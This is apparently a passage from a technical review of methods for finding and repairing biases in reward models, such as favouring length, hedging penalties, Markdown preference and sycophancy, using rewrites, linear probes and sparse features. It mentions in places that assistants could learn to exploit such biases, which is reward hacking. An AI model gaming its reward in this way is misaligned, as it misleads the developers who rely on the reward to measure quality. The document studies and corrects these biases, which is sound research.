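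To estimate how many biases the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases of their own. They chose three attributes that can be detected by matching text: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. For each attribute, they added a constant b to the reward of responses that had it and subtracted b from the score that stood in for the judge's. They also added random noise to both scores, to imitate other influences, and checked whether the proposer would name the attribute.

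It often did, even when the noise was much larger than b. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their search probably has not missed any obvious and pervasive biases. But they also note that the proposer does not seem to rely strictly on the difference between high and low scores. If it suggests cheerful openings whether or not the scores support them, the test partly measures how familiar these attributes are to language models. That familiarity would not help a proposer find an unfamiliar bias. The test also covered only the first step of the search, with ten trials per setting.

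How often an attribute appeared in the sampled responses mattered more. The proposer did best when many of the responses had the attribute and many didn't. It could hardly detect an attribute that was in all of them or none, so the first round can detect almost no rare biases, and later variations have to find them.

### From one scored pair to a tested hypothesis

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model, the explainer, to read a single pair of responses and propose which attribute made one score higher. A proposal passes only if adding the attribute to the lower-scoring response raises its score and removing the attribute from the higher-scoring response lowers its score.

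One of their examples tests a Skywork reward model with 1.7 billion parameters on the prompt "Why can cattle fly?"

1. The reward model gives one response 7.06. It begins by stating that cattle cannot fly and then explains why. The other response gets 0.30. It begins with the biology of cattle, then muddles the point by suggesting that they have wings but are not naturally capable of flight. The reward gap is 6.77.
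2. The explainer proposes that the reward model favors answering the question directly before giving context.
3. A rewriting model puts "No—cattle cannot fly." at the start of the worse response. Its score rises to 3.03, a gain of 2.73.
4. The rewriting model reorders the better response so that the explanation comes first and the conclusion second. Its score falls to 5.75, a loss of 1.31.

Both changes go in the predicted direction, so the hypothesis passes. But besides moving the answer forward, the first edit added a clear, correct statement that the response had lacked, and this correction may have raised the score. The second edit kept the main facts and mostly changed their order, so 1.31 is the better estimate of the effect of answering first. That effect would explain about a fifth of the original gap.

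One pair can't show a systematic effect, and this preference would hardly count as a bias, since most people would rather be told right away that cattle can't fly.

He and colleagues used the same test to train the explainer. They first trained it on 4,825 pairs with explanations by GPT-4o. They then sampled its proposals on 4,000 more pairs, tested them with both edits, and trained it to prefer those that passed both. On 300 new pairs, 38% to 48% of its proposals passed, depending on the reward model and the explainer's size, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's.

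These rates are less impressive than they look because any change in the right direction counts as a success, however small. If an irrelevant edit is equally likely to raise or lower the score, an irrelevant attribute passes both tests a quarter of the time. With a pass rate of 45%, up to four in ten of the passing proposals could then be irrelevant. Real edits may not raise and lower the score equally often, but a single pass is still weak evidence. Wang and colleagues guard against chance passes by averaging over many prompts.

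### Six shortcuts from 50 pairs

To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 scored pairs for each of three reward models and kept a proposal only if it passed both edits and the reward model had disagreed with the human label for that pair. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered what was left. For one of the models, RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six suspected shortcuts:

- padding that repeats the answer at greater length
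- formal or technical wording that makes the same content seem more expert
- restating the user's own details to appear thorough or empathetic
- adding related uses or topics that nobody asked about
- more definite or urgent wording than the content justifies
- precise uncertainty ranges that make an answer look well calibrated

Fifty pairs is a small sample, and the second condition makes it smaller. If the reward model agreed with 80% of the labels, only ten pairs would remain. He and colleagues illustrate the six biases with example rewrites but don't report the average effect of each on the score, so the size of these effects can't be compared with that of the triple spaces.

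The repair experiment offers indirect evidence that the shortcuts matter. For each shortcut, GPT-4o took 500 preference pairs and inserted the shortcut into the rejected responses. A second GPT-4o call checked that the preferred response was still better and did not contain the shortcut. He and colleagues mixed the pairs that passed, 775 for RM-Mistral-7B, with an equal number of ordinary pairs and trained the reward model further on the mix. As a control, they trained a copy on the same total amount of ordinary data.

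The table gives accuracy in percent for the original model, the control and the repaired model, in that order. The first two benchmarks test resistance to reward hacking and to biases in judging, and the third tests general ability.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (8B) | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
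| Skywork (1.7B) | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

The control accounts for more than half of the improvement on RewardHackBench for every model. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted data accounts for most of the improvement in the two older models, with gains of 5.3 and 4.4 points over the control. For the Skywork model, the advantage is at most 0.4 points, which could easily be noise.

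The design could also overcorrect. In every targeted pair the shortcut appears only in the worse response, so the reward model can lower its loss by penalizing the shortcut wherever it occurs. That would be a mistake for uncertainty ranges, which users sometimes need. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models penalize length, so errors in this direction do occur. The JudgeBench scores suggest no great harm, but a more direct test would be to add each shortcut to good responses and check whether the reward model scores them lower.

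### Letting the reward model guide the search

Both of these systems rely on a language model to describe the bias in words. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for failures without first naming an attribute. They use the reward model to guide another model's choice of words as it writes, a technique called controlled decoding. They aim to produce a variant of a response that stays in its original class, preferred or rejected, but gets a score that doesn't fit that class. For example, a good response might remain good while its score drops sharply.

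They then train the reward model on a small number of these failures. This improved robustness by an average of 35% to 45% on Anthropic's HH dataset and PKU BeaverTails, a safety dataset, without making the reward model worse on ordinary data. Assistants optimized against the repaired reward models relied less on spurious correlations, and the quality of their responses did not drop.

A drawback for auditors is that this search returns examples without explanations. Someone still has to work out what the failures have in common, and the proposer in Wang and colleagues' system might help with that. The method also depends on the variants staying in their class, because if rewriting a good response has made it worse, its low score is correct.

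In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues scored and ranked every possible one-token response to certain prompts instead of sampling responses. This method is limited to very short answers.

### How much depends on the proposer, the judge and the rewriter

The proposer's instructions can shape what it finds. When He and colleagues had GPT-4o write the explanations for training, they listed typical shortcuts in the prompt, including unnecessary length, redundancy, prestige language, confidence and validation. At least three of the six shortcuts they later reported, the padding, the expert wording and the definite wording, closely match this list. Each passed the editing test, so the reward model may well favor them, but the explainer had been trained to look for such shortcuts and seems unlikely to propose something like triple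 spaces. Wang and colleagues' decision not to mention biases seems wiser, though their proposer has still learned the usual complaints about chatbot answers.

The choice of prompts also limits the findings, as it would with any fixed set of test examples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic prompts may not resemble what real users ask. In 13 of their 20 topics, no bias survived the filters, which may mean that the reward model is sound on those topics or that the search was too shallow. They also tested only one family of reward models, mainly because of the judge's cost.

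The judge's verdict decides which preferences count as biases, but the rule misses the preference for "Hope this helps!" The phrase raises the score by about 0.9 and adds nothing to an answer about Python. A developer would probably call that preference spurious, and an assistant could easily learn to exploit it. But the rule requires the judge to prefer the response without the phrase, and the judge had no preference, so this candidate failed. It would have passed if the rule had required only that the judge not prefer the response with the phrase. The judge can also be too strict. For example, some people would find it considerate to tell a distressed believer in a conspiracy theory where to get help, and others would find it condescending.

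He and colleagues compare the reward model with preference labels instead, which should reveal biases that a language model would share. They describe the labels as human, but GPT-4 produced the ratings in UltraFeedback, the main dataset they used to train the explainer. If the 50 pairs came from UltraFeedback, the labels may contain a language model's biases. Pathmanathan and Huang don't need a judge to define the bias, but they need the correct class for each response.

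Finally, the rewriter can change more than the auditor intended. When Wang and colleagues checked their rewrites, the attribute was present in at least 92% of the edited responses for 16 of the 17 candidates, and GPT-5-mini gave about 95% or more of each rewriter's edits 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing nothing else. The edits by He and colleagues got similar marks, averaging above 9. High marks do not rule out this problem, as the cattle example shows. In another example from He and colleagues, adding an invitation to specify the type of wave raised the score by 2.47, but the edit also deleted an irrelevant question about the moon. Removing the invitation from the better response lowered the score by only 0.31.

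Using several rewriters exposes some of these accidents. The long TikTok bullets raised the score by 6.37 when GPT-5-mini wrote them, but by less than 1 when either of the other two models did. For the mistakes that get people caught, the judge preferred 57% of Claude Haiku's edits and only 21% of Grok's. On individual responses, the effects measured with any two rewriters correlated at only about 0.5. Rewriting each response a second time can cancel part of the error, but neither team did this.

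The search probably makes the problem worse. To save money, Wang and colleagues used only GPT-5-mini during the five rounds, so an attribute was more likely to be kept if GPT-5-mini's accidental changes raised the score. In the final test, GPT-5-mini's edits had the largest effect of the three rewriters' for 12 of the 17 candidates, when chance would give about six. An auditor who searches with a single rewriter should therefore expect the effects to shrink when another model makes the edits.

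## Measuring a suspected bias with paired responses and linear probes

An auditor who already suspects a bias can measure it with contrast pairs. A behavioral audit computes the average reward gap between the two responses in each pair, and an internal audit compares the reward model's activations on them to build a linear probe. Both use the same labeled pairs, so a flaw in the pairs distorts both the reward gap and the probe's direction.

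### Rewriting twice

Language models write many of these pairs, and they often change more than the auditor asked. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed how much this matters using an attribute that should have no effect, whether a movie review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to rewrite them to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos.

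In one example the original review scored −7.6 and the rewrite −5.6, which suggests that starting with a vowel costs 2.0 points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite so that it started with a vowel again. This third version also scored −5.6. Comparing it with the first rewrite gives an effect of zero, because neither has typos. For responses that have the attribute, the estimate is

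effect of attribute = average of [ r(response rewritten twice) − r(response rewritten once) ]

If a response lacks the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, so the auditor reverses the order of subtraction. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

They prove that the method works under two assumptions. The rewriter's accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must not depend on whether the attribute is present. Typo correction satisfies the first assumption, so rewriting twice removes its effect. But many attributes probably come with changes that violate it. Suppose a rewriter adds twenty words whenever it makes a response friendlier and cuts twenty whenever it makes one colder. If it makes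 a friendly response colder and then friendly again, the two rewrites still differ by twenty words, and the estimate includes the effect of length.

Reber and colleagues also tested several leading reward models of the time. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses in a dataset gave a much larger estimate of the effect of length than double rewriting did. They suggest that reports of length bias may mainly reflect this kind of naive comparison. This result is a good reason to distrust a raw correlation between length and reward. It is weaker evidence against single rewrites, which came close to the right answer when they tested the effect of length on a sentiment classifier.

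### What scores alone can measure

Some pairs can be made by adding a prefix to a response instead of rewriting it. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put a short statement such as "I am a woman." in front of a response. They trained their own reward models, which read both responses at once. One model, trained on upvotes from a Reddit forum for legal advice, preferred the response with "I am a woman." to the same response without it in 98.8% of cases. When only the worse of two responses had this prefix, the model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points.

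"I am a man." also beat no prefix, in 93% of cases, so this model may just reward personal statements. Comparing the two statements directly is more informative, and "I am a woman." won 90% of the time. Reward models trained on Anthropic's HH dataset, whose responses are machine-written, mostly preferred no prefix instead. The underlying language models had different preferences before this training and similar ones after it, so Kumar and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the preference data. As with the triple spaces, an assistant would rarely write such text on its own.

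Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied more common attributes: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used double rewriting to make 100 pairs for each attribute, and three people judged each pair. The researchers then compared these judgments with the preferences of four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork dataset.

The reward models preferred the longer response in 60% of pairs, and people did in 34%. The reward models preferred the response with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people did in 21%. The reward models therefore failed to penalize jargon as people did, though they didn't favor it. An auditor who looked only at the reward models' scores would probably have concluded there was no jargon bias. Both the reward models and people strongly preferred lists, so the models' preference for lists is not spurious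 when judged against human preferences. The reward models chose the sycophantic response slightly less often than people did.

These overall rates are more reliable than the study's main measure, the share of pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the human majority. That share averaged 39%. The annotators' agreement on length averaged 0.72, where a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Random votes would average between 0.71 and 0.75, depending on how often people chose a tie. People leaned against the longer responses overall but hardly agreed on which ones were worse, so even a perfect reward model would disagree with the majority on many of these pairs.

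Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried a repair that doesn't use the model's internals. They had GPT-4o add an attribute to rejected responses and trained the reward models further on the resulting pairs. Disagreement with people fell by 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. It fell by 3 points for length and rose by about 4 or 5 for structure and sycophancy, but the 95% confidence intervals for these three changes all include zero.

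### Length, hedging and answer order in five reward models

Fein and colleagues used paired responses both to measure biases and to build probes. They tested three reward models from the Skywork-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one based on DeBERTa, a smaller type of language model.

On the mathematics problems described earlier, the DeBERTa model ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one 50% of the time when the correct answer was short and 84% when it was long. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 81% with short correct answers to 56% with long ones, and the three Skywork models also did worse when the correct answer was long. Developers had trained these newer models on data curated to prevent a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

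A language model wrote each long answer by rewriting a short correct one, while the incorrect answers were not rewrites. Some of the penalty could therefore be for effects of the rewriting other than length, such as clumsy padding. Rewriting the long answers back to their original length would be an easy way to check this.

The hedging pairs are cleaner because they come from a template and differ only in the hedging prefix. The researchers hold that a reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged incorrect one, and a direct incorrect one last. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. The models also preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged ones. On the mathematics questions, the Skywork model based on Llama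 preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer less than 1% of the time.

The order of the options also affected accuracy. In multiple-choice questions, Fein and colleagues placed the correct answer in each position from A to D and recorded the accuracy at each one. The standard deviation of these four accuracies was 15 to 28 points for DeBERTa, depending on the dataset, and about 1 to 17 points for the newer models. DeBERTa favored the last option, while the newer models favored the first.

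All of these findings come from texts and scores, not from the probes. The probes added a possible repair and some evidence about how simply the reward models represent each bias.

### From pairs to a projection

The probe p is the same difference-of-means direction as before. Removing it from an activation h means finding the closest activation h′ for which p · h′ = 0. Moving h at right angles to p doesn't change p · h, so the smallest change that works is to move h back along p by the distance p · h.

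The result is the ablation formula from earlier. This operation is known as null-space projection, and Fein and colleagues add a strength α to it:

h′ = h − α (p · h) p

With α = 1 the probe reads exactly zero afterwards, because p · p = 1. If the output layer is linear, multiplying both sides by w gives the new score:

r′ = r − α (w · p)(p · h)

The projection therefore subtracts a penalty equal to the probe's reading times a fixed rate. In the toy model from earlier, with w = (0.4, 0) and p = (0.6, 0.8), this rate is 0.24. The long answer, with a reading of 7.0, loses 1.68 points, and the short one, with a reading of 2.0, loses 0.48. The difference of 1.2 equals the original reward gap between them, so the projection removes the gap entirely. With α = 0.5 the gap would be 0.6, and with α = 1.5 it would be −0.6, so the repaired model would score the short answer higher.

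The rate w · p depends on the reward model's weights. If it is zero, removing p does not change the scores, however accurately p detects the attribute. A reward model may represent the length of a response without rewarding it, so an accurate probe is not evidence of a bias. The sign of the rate determines whether removing p lowers or raises the scores of long responses. It lowers them in a model that rewards length and raises them in a model that penalizes it.

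To remove several directions, the auditor first has to make them perpendicular, or the projection will subtract any overlap twice. For (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the auditor subtracts 0.6 × (1, 0) from the second direction, which leaves (0, 0.8), and scales the result to (0, 1). This is called Gram-Schmidt orthogonalization.

### What the projection repaired

The table shows how often, in percent, each reward model ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one, before and after the length direction was removed.

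| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 / 45.8 | 83.7 / 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen (0.6B) | 79.3 / 78.9 | 67.5 / 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen (8B) | 84.9 / 84.5 | 71.0 / 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama (8B) | 81.2 / 81.9 | 56.2 / 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama (8B) | 75.2 / 75.3 | 67.7 / 69.8 |

The difference between short and long answers shrank from 12–25 points to 3–6 for the two Skywork-Qwen models and AllenAI. The change for Skywork-Llama was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's high accuracy on long answers depended entirely on length, and without that cue the model can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

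Removing the hedging direction worked even better, cutting the average accuracy lost by hedging a correct answer from 22.6 points to about zero. The repaired models also kept some preference for directness when it was justified. Averaged over four datasets, Skywork-Llama had preferred the direct version of a correct answer 98% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 94% on those it got wrong. After the repair, the figures were 65% and 39%. The reward model apparently contained some information about whether it was right, but a large, nearly constant penalty on hedging had hidden it. But the repaired model prefers a needless hedge in about a third of the cases where it ranks the answers correctly.

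A probe built from one fixed phrase might detect only that phrase. To check for this, Fein and colleagues looked at 257 cases in RewardBench 2 where the projection changed which response a reward model preferred. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses 3.29 out of 10 for expressed uncertainty, and the previously preferred ones 2.40. The effect is modest, but the direction seems to capture more than that phrase.

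In a related experiment, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and checked whether the reward model favored higher confidence on questions it could answer. For the larger Skywork-Qwen model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at strength α = 1 and fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For Skywork-Llama, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1 but stayed at 0.35 at α = 0.5. No single α suits every model, so a developer needs labeled examples to choose its value.

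The results for answer order were mixed. On the mathematics questions, the projection cut DeBERTa's standard deviation across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3. The best result for a newer model was a drop from 10.8 to 7.9, and the smallest Skywork model's drop from 17.2 to 16.0 was not significant. Most of the bias remained in the newer models, although Fein and colleagues count it among those a linear repair can handle.

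### Biases that resisted

Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and position low-complexity biases because removing one direction, or a few for position, reduces them. They say high-complexity biases, such as sycophancy and model style, resist this repair.

To measure sycophancy, researchers had the user suggest a wrong answer to questions that the reward model ranked correctly without a suggestion. The reward models switched to the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers then built a probe from responses that agreed with the user's suggestion and responses that did not, and removed the probe's direction. In the AllenAI model, the average rate of switching to a wrong suggestion fell only from 52% to 50%, while the rate at which a correct suggestion fixed the model's own mistake fell from 82% to 28%. The larger Skywork-Qwen model did a little better. Its rate of switching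 to wrong suggestions fell from 26% to 18%, but the rate at which correct suggestions helped also fell, from 44% to 26%.

This outcome is unsurprising given the probe's labels. They separate agreement from disagreement, whether or not the user is right, so removing the direction should weaken agreement with both correct and wrong suggestions. A probe for agreement with wrong suggestions only might do better, if the model has a separate direction for it.

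Fein and colleagues looked for one with iterative null-space projection. They trained a linear classifier to separate two groups of activations, removed the classifier's direction from the activations, and trained a second classifier on what was left. The table shows the range of AUCs across the five reward models. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher value to a random example from the first group than to one from the second, so 0.5 is chance.

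| Groups to separate | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short answers | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged and direct answers | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position of the answer | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Agreement with wrong and with correct users | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Model styles | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

As the classification predicts, one direction separates the groups well for length and hedging, and removing it leaves little separation. The main exception is length in the smallest Skywork model, where the AUC only fell from 1.00 to 0.77. For sycophancy, even the first classifier did poorly. This supports the view that no single direction in the final layer distinguishes harmful agreement from helpful agreement, although an earlier layer might contain one.

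The evidence for a style bias is weaker, because the results are much like those for position. Fein and colleagues measured style as the probability a given language model assigns to a response, compared with the median of nine other language models. They correlated this measure with the reward on 4,800 real responses. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but the largest was 0.37, between the smallest Skywork reward model and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

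All five reward models tended to give higher scores to responses that were relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and lower scores to those that were relatively probable under the much weaker Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. This may be because the stronger model assigns more probability to better responses, in which case some of this "style bias" is a legitimate preference for quality. These are correlations in existing text, so a better test would use contrast pairs made by having a model rewrite the same content in different styles.

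### A sycophancy penalty under optimization

An earlier study had more success with sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on a reward model's activations and subtracted its output S from the reward R:

new reward = R − λ S

Suppose one response has a reward of 2.0 and a sycophancy score of 3, and another has a reward of 1.6 and a score of −1. With λ = 0.2, the new rewards are 1.4 and 1.8, so the second response now ranks higher. The projection described above is also a penalty of this kind, but the reward model's weights determine its λ. Choosing λ directly lets the developer penalize sycophancy even in a reward model that doesn't favor it.

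Papadatos and Freedman found that a probe trained only on opinion questions learned to penalize all agreement, so they added questions with known answers and labeled agreement with the user on these as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. They also included open-ended questions and feedback on poems, for a total of about 400 examples. Probes on the middle layers worked best, and the one at layer 16 classified 94% of unseen examples correctly.

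They tested the penalty with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The language model commented on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. They measured how much more often the comments became more positive when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. As N rose to 32, this difference grew under the original reward of UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, but shrank under the new reward.

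When the researchers selected responses by the original reward from a second reward model, Starling-RM, sycophancy already fell, and adding the penalty reduced it further. The success of a penalty therefore doesn't show that the reward model had the bias. Selecting responses by the original reward is a way to check for the bias that requires only the model's scores.

The test also resembled the training data, since one of the four training sets consisted of feedback on poems. In that set, the sycophantic comments were positive or negative to match the user's opinion, and the others were always neutral. A probe that merely favored a neutral tone would also have passed the test. Papadatos and Freedman left to future work whether the penalty makes responses worse in other ways, so their result doesn't contradict the trade-off Fein and colleagues found.

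### Whether the repairs help in use

The projections made little difference on RewardBench 2. Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%, and removing the hedging direction left it at 70.1%. No model lost more than about two points. Fein and colleagues formally tested whether the loss was smaller than five points, a generous margin given that the five best models on the leaderboard were only about five points apart.

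The length experiments also used best-of-N selection with 64 responses per prompt. On mathematics problems, removing the length direction raised the average accuracy of the selected answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. This whole gain came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, and no other model changed by more than 0.2 points. In the newer models, the correlation between length and reward among responses to the same question was at most 0.03 in absolute value even before the removal. These models did penalize artificially lengthened answers, but the penalty hardly affected their choice between answers that a language model had written normally.

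On open-ended prompts from the benchmark AlpacaEval, the repair improved the selected responses for four of the five models in a length-adjusted comparison. The exception was AllenAI, whose repaired version won 46% of comparisons with the original. This was the newer model with the largest length bias on the mathematics problems, and the projection had improved it most there. The researchers built new probes from AlpacaEval responses for this test because the probe from the mathematics problems might not have suited open-ended text.

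They also compared the projection with an existing correction that uses only lengths and scores. It estimates how reward varies with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. This reduced the overall correlation between length and reward on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average correlation among responses to the same prompt still had a magnitude of 0.12, compared with 0.04 for the projection. On the mathematics problems, the score-based correction lowered accuracy to 61.2%. The projection was clearly better here, but some of its advantage may come from how the researchers fitted it. On AlpacaEval, they built the probe from the longest and shortest responses to each prompt, whereas the score-based method pooled all prompts. A correction that estimated the length trend within each prompt would be a fairer test of whether the activations are needed.

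## Whether sparse features isolate a bias better than simpler directions

As the toy model showed, removing the direction for a bias can also damage a reward model's judgment of content. Sparse features might separate the bias from that judgment more cleanly. Two studies from 2026 report that they do, one for Markdown formatting and one for altered responses that reverse a reward model's preference. But both compare sparse features with a cruder operation than the projection Fein and colleagues used, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks.

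### Ten features for Markdown

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, looked for features that respond to Markdown, the markup that produces bold text, headings, lists and code blocks. They had GPT-4.1 mini write answers in Markdown and then delete the markup without changing the words. Filtering left 500 pairs, divided equally between chat, reasoning, mathematics and code. These contrast pairs are unusually clean because a program can confirm that the markup is gone, and the researchers found no change in content when they read 50 pairs themselves.

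The sparse features came from Llama Scope, an existing public set of autoencoders for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 features per layer. All six reward models in the main experiment descend from this language model.

For every pair i and feature j, they averaged the feature's value over the tokens of each response and took the difference:

dᵢⱼ = (average value in the Markdown response) − (average value in the plain response)

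They then scored each feature by how large and how consistent this difference was:

scoreⱼ = μⱼ / (σⱼ + ε)

Here μⱼ is the mean of dᵢⱼ over all pairs and σⱼ is its variance, both rescaled to between 0 and 1, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.01, a feature with a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.3 scores 2.6, while one with a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.04 scores 6. The formula can therefore rank a weak but steady feature above a strong one that varies from pair to pair.

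Sun and colleagues kept the ten features with the highest scores in layers 0 to 9. Most of the top 100 candidates were in layers 1 to 3. They take this as evidence that reward models encode formatting early, as a surface property of the text. They did not search the later layers, so formatting features may exist there too.

Contrast pairs were needed because searching the features' labels for "Markdown" would miss relevant features. One selected feature is active on the asterisks that mark bold text, but its automatic label describes sections highlighting key attributes of items. Another is active on bold and italic markers, but its label describes data structures and functions in programming. A third responds to asterisks and dashes in code comments, so removing it may affect more than formatting.

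To remove the features, Sun and colleagues encode the activation of each ordinary token, set the selected features to zero and decode the result. This gives

h′ = ĥ − Σ zⱼDⱼ

where ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation, zⱼ the value of a selected feature and Dⱼ its dictionary direction. The rest of the reward model then runs on h′ instead of h. This needs no training and adds 10% to 15% to the cost of scoring a response.

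### Results on RM-Bench

The researchers tested the method on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs better and worse responses in different styles. The better response has richer formatting than the worse one in Easy comparisons, the same formatting in Normal ones, and plainer formatting in Hard ones. A reward model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on all three.

The table shows percent accuracy for, in order, the original reward model, the model after subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations (the baseline discussed below), and the model with the ten features set to zero.

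| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 / 20.8 / 83.9 | 74.9 / 54.0 / 74.1 | 47.3 / 81.5 / 56.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 / 46.8 / 81.1 | 73.4 / 46.4 / 71.2 | 47.5 / 49.6 / 54.9 |
| URM | 83.9 / 20.3 / 78.3 | 73.7 / 54.2 / 73.0 | 53.7 / 80.9 / 61.0 |
| AllenAI, from the base model | 85.5 / 43.1 / 81.3 | 73.3 / 48.7 / 71.8 | 51.0 / 55.7 / 54.4 |
| AllenAI, from the instruction-tuned model | 90.7 / 65.1 / 87.1 | 75.8 / 60.9 / 75.1 | 43.8 / 52.6 / 50.1 |
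| Tulu 3 | 91.9 / 53.9 / 86.4 | 73.8 / 48.6 / 73.6 | 33.9 / 44.4 / 44.2 |

Zeroing the features raised Hard accuracy by 7.3 points on average and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.1. The Easy loss is to be expected, because the preference for formatting had been helping the models on those comparisons. Normal accuracy fell by only 1.0 point, so the models kept nearly all of their ability to judge content. In a smaller reward model based on Gemma 2, with a different set of public autoencoders, Hard accuracy similarly rose from 39.1% to 44.8% and Normal accuracy barely changed.

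When Sun and colleagues suppressed the features, the average difference between Easy and Hard accuracy fell from 41.9 points to 29.5, so about 70% of it remained. Their claim that suppression eliminates format-based differences is therefore overstated. Some of the remaining difference may come from differences in style other than Markdown, and ten features may also be too few. When the researchers zeroed up to 50 features in the Skywork model, Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy moved closer together, while Normal accuracy stayed between 74.0% and 74.9%.

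Because the six reward models share a dictionary, an auditor can find features in one and remove them from another. Removing the Skywork model's ten features raised Hard accuracy in all five of the other models, by between 1.3 and 28.4 points, but lowered overall accuracy in four of them. Tulu 3 gained the most, with Hard accuracy rising from 33.9% to 62.3%, but its Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and its Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%. It was now more accurate when the better response was the plainer one, so removing the features had reversed the bias and damaged its judgment of content. The features seem to represent formatting in all of these models, but each model uses them differently, so an auditor who reuses a list of features has to measure the effect in each model.

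Sun and colleagues also tried the method on politeness. They took 200 plain-text pairs from mathematics and code, and had GPT-4.1 mini add phrases such as "glad to help" to the worse responses. This lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Removing politeness features, which they had found in the same way, raised it to 66.0%. The drop is only nine pairs, so this is weak evidence. They also don't report the model's accuracy on the original pairs after removing the features. If the removal raised that accuracy too, some of the recovery would be unrelated to politeness.

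### Why subtracting the average difference failed

The baseline in the middle of each cell tests whether the sparse features are necessary. Sun and colleagues averaged the difference between Markdown and plain activations at each target layer to get a vector d, then subtracted it from the activations of every response:

h′ = h − d

After the subtraction, most of the Normal accuracies fell close to 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing between two responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that d mixes formatting with content, and that effective debiasing requires sparse decomposition.

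The Skywork results suggest that the model not only lost information but also gained a strong preference against formatting. Losing information alone would have moved its Easy, Normal and Hard accuracies toward 50%. Easy accuracy fell to 20.8% and Hard accuracy rose to 81.5% because the model chose the plainer response about 80% of the time in both cases. The drop in Normal accuracy from 74.9% to 54.0% shows that it also lost most of its ability to judge content. URM, which its developers fine-tuned from this Skywork model, behaved in almost the same way.

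Subtracting a fixed vector is an odd way to remove a bias because it shifts every response by the same amount, including plain responses with no Markdown. Suppose the activation's component along the formatting direction is 3 for one response and 1 for another, and the average difference is 2. Subtracting that average leaves 1 and −1, so the two responses still differ by 2. If the output layer came next, both scores would change equally and the ranking would stay the same. Rankings can change only because the layers that follow are nonlinear and receive activations unlike those they were trained on.

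The projection that Fein and colleagues used would set both components to zero, because it removes each response's component along the direction. Zeroing a sparse feature works similarly, subtracting the feature's value times its direction, so it subtracts nothing from a token where the feature is inactive. The comparison in *SteerRM* therefore confounds two differences, since the sparse-feature method both replaces a dense direction with sparse features and makes the correction depend on the response.

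The two methods also edit the model at different points. Fein and colleagues edit only the activation that feeds the output layer, so their projection just subtracts a penalty from the score. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, even when they removed the length, hedging and position directions together. Sun and colleagues subtract d from every ordinary token at several early layers, which affects everything computed afterwards. Their subtractions also accumulate, because each layer adds to the activation it receives. A difference that arises in layer 1 is probably still present in layers 2 and 3, so the averages for all three layers will contain it, and subtracting all three will remove it three times.

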